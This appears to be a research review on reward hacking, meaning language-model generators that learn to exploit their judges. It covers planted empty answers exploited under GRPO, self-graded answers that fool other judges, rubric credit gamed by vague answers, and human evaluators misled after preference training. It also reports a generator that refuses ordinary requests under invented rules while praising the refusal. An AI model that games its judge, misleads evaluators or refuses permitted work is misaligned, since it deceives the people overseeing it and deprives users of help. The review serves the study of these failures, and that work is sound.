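Lyu and colleagues' small generator almost never wrote empty answers on its own, so they taught it to. For one training run, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, after replacing 40 of the solutions with a lone opening brace, "{", and 20 with the words "Thought process:". The model then gave the brace as its whole answer to 2.6% of hard problems and the phrase to 0.6%. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, had accepted the brace on 69% of problems in the audit and the phrase on 86%.

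During training, the generator wrote 256 answers per step, eight to each of 32 hard problems. At the start, about seven of the 256 answers were braces, and the judge accepted four or five of them. By step 40 the generator was clearly exploiting the brace, and by step 300, when the run ended, it had switched to the phrase.

### One accepted answer in a group of eight

The training method in this run, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a group of answers to the same problem. The judge scores each answer, here 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The optimizer subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how much the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

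Suppose the judge accepts one answer out of eight. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331, so

advantage of the accepted answer = (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65

advantage of each rejected answer = (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38.

| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
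| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The update therefore reinforces an accepted brace much more strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only accepted answer, than on an easy one. If the generator solves a problem only once in 20 attempts, a perfect judge rejects all eight answers in a group 66% of the time, and the generator learns nothing from that group. If a flawed judge accepts a brace in such a group, the update makes the brace more probable and the seven genuine attempts less probable.

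The group's total effect on the generator is less lopsided. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from a group is proportional to its standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favors accepted answers and the average direction that favors rejected ones. For the same difference in direction, a group of eight with one accepted answer produces an update 66% as large as a group of eight with four. Without division by the standard deviation, the update would be proportional to the square of the standard deviation, and the figure would be 44%. Dividing gives extra weight to problems where the judge accepts very few answers or nearly all of them, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a "question-level difficulty bias".

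### From the first rewards to the takeover

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO to natural selection. A kind of answer becomes more common if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group, and less common otherwise. If the judge accepts a share a of answers of one kind and a share q of all answers, the average advantage of that kind is roughly

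(a − q) / √(q × (1 − q)).

At the start of the run above, the judge accepted about 22% of all answers, so the formula gives the brace an advantage of about 1.1 and the phrase about 1.5. The phrase gained more each time the generator wrote it, but the generator wrote the brace nearly five times as often, so the judge rewarded the brace about 4.6 times per step and the phrase 1.2 times. Each reward made the brace slightly more common, which led to more rewards.

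Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues tested the generator on separate problems. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points for two tests in a row. The brace reached this threshold at step 40. By then the judge accepted only about one in five genuine attempts, compared with more than two in three braces.

As the brace became more common in the groups, q rose toward 69% and the brace's advantage shrank toward zero. The phrase, which the judge accepted 86% of the time, still had an advantage of about 0.4. It passed the same threshold at step 170 and had replaced the brace by the end. A second pattern can replace the first only if the generator keeps writing it. In another run, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had already disappeared from the generator's answers, so the first one stayed dominant.

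### Predicting which error comes first

Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. Exposure depends on how often the generator writes the pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

Their main experiment tested this measure in 36 runs with seven judges. For 33 runs, they planted all 14 classes of empty or manipulative answer from their audit in the fine-tuning data. Each class made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting generators, so a pattern that the judge often accepted was common in one generator and rare in another. The other three runs started from a generator fine-tuned on clean examples.

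The generator exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and the generator wrote it most often in only 2. In 5 runs neither was true, so knowing only the judge's false-positive rates or only how often the generator wrote each pattern would not have been enough to identify it.

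Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, as one would expect if a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times first. The actual number of rewards varied between 234 and 804.

The fine-tuned DeepSeek judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the original model, but this did not protect it from exploitation. On hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three.

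The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because they come from only three starting generators. Ten further runs, for which the researchers recorded their predictions in advance, provide stronger support. In four of these, the researchers used a rule to make the judge reject one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. The other six, which include the run with the brace and the phrase, each had two planted patterns in 3–4% of the fine-tuning examples, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six.

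### Why only hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems. The original generator had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems. In 7 pairs, the generator exploited the judge only in the run on hard problems. There were no pairs in which it exploited the judge only in the run on easy problems.

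The judges accepted 14.7% of the patterned answers on both sets, so they were not more lenient on hard problems. However, they accepted other answers less often on hard problems. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all answers to hard problems and 61–67% of all answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains only part of this gap, since the advantage would still have been about twice as large without it. On easy problems, a pattern that the judge accepts 69% of the time is accepted only slightly more often than an honest attempt. The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, which may have contributed to the result.

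### What happens without planting

The generator did not exploit the judge in any of the three runs without planted patterns. Even if the judge had accepted every such answer, the natural exposure would have been about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. Extrapolating the fitted relation between exposure and timing gives more than 10,000 steps before exploitation, compared with the 300 in the experiment. This estimate lies far outside the data, but it suggests that the runs without planted patterns are weak evidence about longer training.

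Huang, Zeng and colleagues planted nothing, but their 7-billion-parameter generator still found and exploited such errors in the same fine-tuned DeepSeek judge. The planting experiment is therefore good evidence about which known pattern a generator will exploit first, but not about how often exploitation arises without planting or which unlisted patterns a larger generator might find.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

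A judge can make many errors without giving the generator anything to exploit. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, the judge errs at random and accepts any correct answer with one probability (the true-positive rate) and any wrong answer with another (the false-positive rate). As long as the true-positive rate is higher, correct answers have the larger advantage, and training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge, though more slowly. If the false-positive rate is higher, accuracy falls to zero. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, with random errors added to the rewards, training switched from raising accuracy to lowering it at the point where the two rates were equal, as predicted.

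The brace breaks the model's assumptions in two ways. The judge accepts it far more often than other wrong answers, and the generator can use it on every problem. A correct solution would earn an even higher reward, but the generator has to work out a new one for each problem.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested repeatable errors by building judges that accept any answer containing a chosen word. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums with decimals, where training with a perfect judge raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, so accuracy rose but leveled off below what it reached with a perfect judge. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

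The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences. Common sequences caused collapse if they usually appeared in wrong answers and a plateau if they went with correct ones. Rare sequences associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before they had much effect. Starting frequency mattered, as in the exposure results, but the damage also depended on what else the generator did when it produced the rewarded pattern.

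The judge's initial false-positive rate did not predict the outcome here either. One judge accepted sums that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and another accepted errors in only one direction. The second judge accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training against it gave worse results, probably because the generator learned to err consistently in that direction.

A judge's real errors may also be repeatable on a single problem but useless to the model on others. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, using the original tests as the judge. These tests, about three per task, accepted the same wrong programs every time. Their errors raised the measured reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the accepted programs that failed a larger set of tests contained real bugs. But the share of rewarded wrong programs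 did not grow beyond its early level over 400 steps. Replacing the original tests with the larger set improved accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made, and found the same wrong outputs in samples from before training. The 55 wrong programs in the most common category of error were all different. A likely reason exploitation did not grow is that, unlike a brace, a bug that passes three tests on one task doesn't help on the next.

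### When ordinary mistakes are enough

Judges without a correct answer to compare with are easier to exploit because they accept many of the mistakes a generator already makes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train generators of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. Wang gave the judge the problem and the solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The more strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No", the higher the reward. Wang counted a solution as accepted if its score passed a threshold that 80% of correct solutions met at the start.

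Before training, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of the smaller generator's wrong solutions. Each training step had 64 solutions, about three quarters of them wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 13 wrong solutions per step from the beginning, and there was no need to plant any.

The table shows results for the smaller generator, which started with 33% accuracy on 200 held-out problems. Discrimination is the probability that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Depth is how far the judge's false-positive rate had moved from its starting value toward 100% over steps 101 to 150.

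| Judge | Discrimination | Held-out solutions accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
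| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Wang tested 12 pairings of generator and judge, including five with the larger generator. No pairing's average held-out accuracy rose more than 4 points above its starting value, although acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

The accepted wrong solutions were fluent, and most had the right format. One correctly worked out that there were 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them to get 31, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted solutions that an automatic check had marked wrong, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

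To test whether the judges had caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with ground truth as the reward. The larger generator gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the training method could improve it when the reward was correct. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. However, its sharp declines under the weaker judges did not occur with ground truth.

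These accuracy figures are for solutions that use each generator's most probable wording throughout. Randomly sampled solutions did become more accurate. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, their accuracy rose by 13 points for the smaller generator and 23 for the larger one by training step 50, while accuracy with the most probable wording hardly changed. Training had mostly made the samples more like the wording that was already most probable. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of training samples could have mistaken this gain for learning to solve new problems.

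### Judge quality or the capability gap

How quickly and deeply a generator exploits a judge may depend on the judge's quality or on the gap in capability between the judge and the generator. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) support the second explanation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

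In Wang's results, generators tended to exploit more discriminating judges less deeply. The rank correlation between discrimination and depth across the 12 pairings was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent when many share a judge or a generator. Discrimination also leaves much of the variation in depth unexplained. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had nearly the same discrimination, but generators exploited them to depths of 0.85 and 0.67, respectively.

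To test what determines how quickly a generator exploits its judge, Wang planned two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead over its generator was the less discriminating one. If the size of the lead determined the speed, that judge should have taken at least as long to exploit. In both comparisons, its generator exploited it sooner.

| Judge and generator | Judge's size relative to generator | Discrimination | Steps until depth reached 0.5 |
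|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B judging 0.5B | 6.3 times | 0.84 | 26 |
| Qwen 7B judging 1.5B | 4.9 times | 0.87 | 90 |
| Qwen 1.5B judging 0.5B | 3.1 times | 0.74 | 19 |
| Qwen 3B judging 1.5B | 2.0 times | 0.81 | 37 |

These comparisons count against the simple gap view, but they don't establish that judge quality determines the speed. Across all 12 pairings, speed did not clearly correlate with either discrimination or the gap. There were also only two generators, so Wang's measure of the gap is the judge's discrimination on a transformed scale minus one of two constants. This makes the two explanations hard to separate.

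Keeping the judge fixed and changing the generator is a more direct test, but the results were mixed. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger generator reached a depth of 0.5 sooner than the smaller one, as the gap view predicts, but there was no clear difference in when they reached 0.3. Against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger generator took longer to reach 0.3.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a more flexible version of the gap view. They treat oversight as a game and give each model two Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as the system that tries to evade oversight. Then

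probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Each rating rises linearly with the model's general capability between a minimum and a maximum, but the slope can differ between the two roles. In a debate game about factual questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading judges. In a game about hiding flaws in code, capability helped the hider more than the inspector.

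The same gap in general capability can therefore lead to very different outcomes. If a more capable generator is hardly better at fooling the judge, as in the debate game, most of the variation comes from the judge, which would be consistent with Wang's results on depth. But the models in these games were prompted rather than trained against the overseer, so the ratings may not predict what optimization would find.

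Kenton and colleagues trained a generator against a judge that it soon surpassed, and found that the generator exploited the judge faster when they weakened the judge further. Either the judge's lower quality or the wider gap between generator and judge could explain this, because weakening a judge causes both.

Wang's one pairing of a generator with a smaller judge does not settle the matter, because the two models solved nearly the same share of held-out problems (58.5% for the 0.6-billion-parameter judge and 61% for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator). The generator exploited this judge no sooner than it exploited a 1.5-billion-parameter judge of similar discrimination, but the smaller judge came from a different model family. Depth was uninformative because it was already 0.97 with the larger judge. A cleaner test would use judges that are clearly worse at the task than the generator,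 and vary the generator's ability while keeping the judge the same.

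## Training against language-model judges

A generator can learn to exploit a judge as capable as itself. In experiments by Zhou, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 served as both generator and judge, training on its own verdicts. Self-grading appeals to developers because it requires no human labels or answer key.

### A model that grades its own answers

The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and used DPO to make the accepted ones more probable. Zhou measured the effect by checking the model's final answers to 1,319 new problems against the official answers.

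On average over three runs, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before training, although only 20.9% were correct. After training, it accepted 93.8% of the answers, and 20.2% were correct. In one run, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, while the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

Because the model was judging itself, training might have made it a more lenient judge rather than a more convincing generator. Zhou checked this on 128 problems by having the untrained model judge answers from the original and trained generators. It accepted 65% of the original generator's wrong answers and 89% of the trained generator's, so the answers themselves had changed. The accepted wrong answers were neatly structured, contained arithmetic mistakes, and were shorter on average than before.

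Zhou also repeated the training but rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct one. The judge–truth gap then changed by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points, whereas training on the judge's verdicts had raised acceptance by 14 points in the same comparison. The rise in acceptance was therefore caused by the verdicts rather than by DPO itself. The verdicts explain less of why accuracy stayed flat, since even a reward based on the correct answers raised it by only 3 points.

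Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by switching off the model's usual reasoning and requiring it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. As a result, it gave many wrong answers to problems it could mostly have solved. When it reasoned step by step on a related set of problems, it was right 84% of the time, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run, so the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. The gap between 94% acceptance and 20% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the gap to expect from a generator that is usually right.

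Accuracy can also be low when models write out their reasoning. On 120 recent programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on wrote correct programs 30% of the time, and it accepted 45% of its own wrong programs before any optimization. In Wang's experiments, the generators also wrote out their solutions, and acceptance rose without a matching rise in held-out accuracy.

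A generator does not always learn to exploit its judge, even when most of its answers are wrong. Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, which answered correctly about 24% of the time. The acceptance rate rose from 65% to 81–86% in three runs but did not rise in the other two, although the runs differed only in their random seed. In the three runs where it rose, 40–44% of answers hit the length limit, up from 14%, so the generator may have gained approval partly by writing longer answers.

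### Whether other judges accept the same errors

Near-empty replies fool many judges, but a fluent wrong answer might succeed only because of quirks in the judge that rewarded it. Zhou tested this by giving the Qwen generator's answers to models that had played no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Lead of correct answers over wrong ones in acceptance, before → after |
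|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |

The errors transferred to every judge. The largest judge was the most resistant, but it still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, but it also accepted fewer correct answers than before, so it became nearly as bad as the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

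On 255 problems, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted the trained generator's wrong answer, although they had not all accepted the original generator's. On 117 of those problems, none of the three had accepted the original generator's answer.

The generator failed to exploit Gemma in some runs, which allows a comparison. Zhou had Qwen3 4B judge the answers from three of the five runs. Qwen's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in the two runs where the generator had exploited Gemma, and fell to 31% in the run where it had not. DPO training without exploitation is therefore unlikely to produce answers that fool other judges.

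### Reasoning judges and a deceived gold judge

A developer might strengthen the judge by giving it an answer key, but this does not always protect a weak judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the true answer to each mathematics problem. The generator still earned high scores by adding unnecessary brackets and web-page tags, while its accuracy on test problems peaked early. Many open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, have no answer key.

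Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether letting a judge reason before scoring helps. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to imitate these scores. Some judges gave a score directly. Others were trained first to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning to predict its scores.

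The researchers trained three generators, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that scored directly, the training judge's score approached the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

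In training against the judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer who relied on the gold judge would have called this a success. The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did little to predict the difference, as measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during generator training |
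|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, scores directly using the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasons, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasons, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from the Llama generator trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The generator was refusing ordinary requests based on invented rules and adding text that praised the refusal. The gold judge's instructions already included rules against manipulative outputs. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to target this pattern, the gold judge still failed to detect it.

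The same generator also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on a set of difficult prompts. A Llama generator trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, again with manipulative outputs.

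Two strong judges thus gave high marks to answers that no reader would want, so their agreement was not evidence of quality. Both are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses that judges from other companies lack. The other two generators did not score as high on the benchmark, which suggests that finding such a strategy depends partly on the starting model.

The gold score may have risen because a judge trained to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning also acquires that judge's weaknesses. This may also explain why reasoning judges looked worse in the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, where the gold judge learned from readers' votes and did not supply the training judges' reasoning.

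### What a generator inherits from its judge

When a judge rewards an error on one question, it harms the generator's answers to other questions only if something the generator learned carries over to them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what carries over in 814 training runs with two generators of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The generators answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

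Generators mostly learned which wrong answers were rewarded on specific training questions, and this carried over little to new questions. A judge accepted its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. After a generator was trained against it, this grader accepted 83–85% of the generator's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

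This seems to conflict with Zhou's experiments, in which the generator's errors became more convincing on problems it had never seen. The form of the answer may explain the difference. Yue and Vance found that form carries over to new questions. In all eight runs, training against a grader that favored long answers led to longer answers on new questions. A generator can learn to present the working in a mathematical solution convincingly on any problem, but a one-word answer to a factual question gives it much less to present.

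Training can also teach a generator to avoid a kind of question if the judge rejects correct answers to it. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama generator answered 12 of these correctly, but one judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, the generator responded "I don't know" to 98% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

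The judge was not badly wrong about any of these answers. For example, it put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 96%. But at its default setting it accepted so many wrong answers that generators never learned to abstain, so the researchers also tested it with a stricter threshold, which was about 98% in this case. With the stricter threshold, the judge rejected answers that it only slightly doubted.

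To confirm that these few verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the 12 training answers in question. They used a threshold at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The generator refused 5% of unseen questions about the capitals of former states when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Generators trained under the strict threshold could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", these generators gave the right answer to at least 90% of the questions they had refused.

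A generator can exaggerate its judge's bias against a topic. A judge based on OLMo 2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The generator trained against this judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the loss of answers about former states, because generators trained with random rejections abstained just as often, but on different questions.

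By contrast, little of the judge's knowledge carried over to new questions. Even generators trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, gained only about one corrected answer per 100 new questions from what the grader knew. On average, they were not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if those answers disagreed. This is because a reward can only select among answers the generator already gives, and the judge is not available when the generator answers a new question.

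These results come from short factual answers and from training with a KL penalty that kept the generators close to their starting point. Yue and Vance did not establish whether blind spots carry over in the same way when a generator writes longer texts.

### Training against written rubrics

For longer texts, developers often replace a single overall score with a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and in the simplest version

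reward = (total weight of satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all criteria).

If a medical question has criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that satisfies only the first two gets a reward of 0.8. If the judge wrongly credits the third, the reward rises to 1.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters this way, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the generator's answers to a separate set of questions. On difficult medical questions, the larger generator's score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The scores of both smaller generators also declined from their peaks.

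*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter generator against either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous test, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

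| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the generator was therefore mostly learning to earn undeserved credit late in training. The more accurate judge made about a seventh as many such errors, but they were of similar kinds. Both judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

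A more accurate judge cannot correct a rubric that omits part of what makes an answer good. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, it rated the trained answers about 1 point higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

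Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being accurate or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. This explanation fits their finding that answers were longer and contained more false claims, but they did not test it by changing the rubrics. The ratings made without a rubric also come from language models, which have their own biases.

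In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses to learn which ones a generator finds first. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter generator exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the generator produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus, which would match the role of frequency in the experiments with planted braces.

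The generator tended to start exploiting a feature sooner if the feature was already more strongly associated with successful answers. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 on the two datasets, and exploitation began at steps 478 and 460. In the three settings with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, it began by step 116. Features that accompany good answers spread along with them, which would make early exploitation hard to distinguish from real progress. The six runs used one small generator, so they are limited evidence for a general pattern.

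Training with a planted bonus for self-praise could leave the generator worse than it was before training. On a health benchmark, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

### Evidence from larger models

The generators in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the tasks are narrow, so the results may not apply to frontier models. But within the range tested, size gave little protection. In Zhou's self-grading experiment, the final gap was 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gap was closer to the maximum possible because it made fewer errors. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run against GPT-4o mini with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of undeserved new credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25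 points.

Evidence from frontier developers is scarcer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe an experiment at OpenAI in which they deliberately trained an unnamed model against a weaker judge. The task was to write texts whose sentences had specified numbers of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge became less accurate at detecting violations.

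The same model also wrote a separate report on whether it had followed the instructions, and the same weak judge rewarded this report only for honesty. The judge's accuracy on these reports rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues think the model was honest because this was easier than exploiting the judge. Writing a sentence of exactly 12 words is hard, but admitting that a sentence has the wrong length and checking that admission are both easy. A weak judge may therefore be safe to train against when a correct output is also the easiest way to win its approval.

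Large judges still make errors that a generator could exploit. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models on proofs that experts had checked, and counted a rejection as correct only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts'. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected 55.8% of flawed proofs. gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge that the Llama generator deceived, correctly rejected 32.0%, although it accepted more than 95% of valid proofs. These proofs were not optimized against the judges, so the results don't show that a generator would find the errors.

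Training against a language-model judge can nevertheless succeed on hard problems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to write mathematical proofs with a language model as the judge and performed strongly in competition mathematics. Its developers alternated between improving the judge and using it to train the generator, whereas nearly all the experiments above kept the judge fixed. They also checked whether the flaws the judge reported were real.

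## Whether preference training teaches models to mislead people

In nearly all of these experiments, the judge was a model. Testing whether training makes a generator better at fooling people takes more work, because people have to judge its outputs before and after training, and the researchers have to know which outputs are correct. The main study to do this is by Wen and colleagues, and it is the source of the Belphin example. Later researchers have disputed what it shows.

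### People's verdicts before and after training

Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter generators in three settings. In the first two, the generators answered story questions like the one about the Belphins. The first setting used a task-specific reward model, trained on about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments for such answers. The second used a general reward model, trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. In the third, the generators did the programming task and were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests.

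Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated answers to the story questions, and 10 students evaluated the programs. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the trained or the untrained generator. They judged both generators on 250 story questions and 250 programming problems, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

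| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

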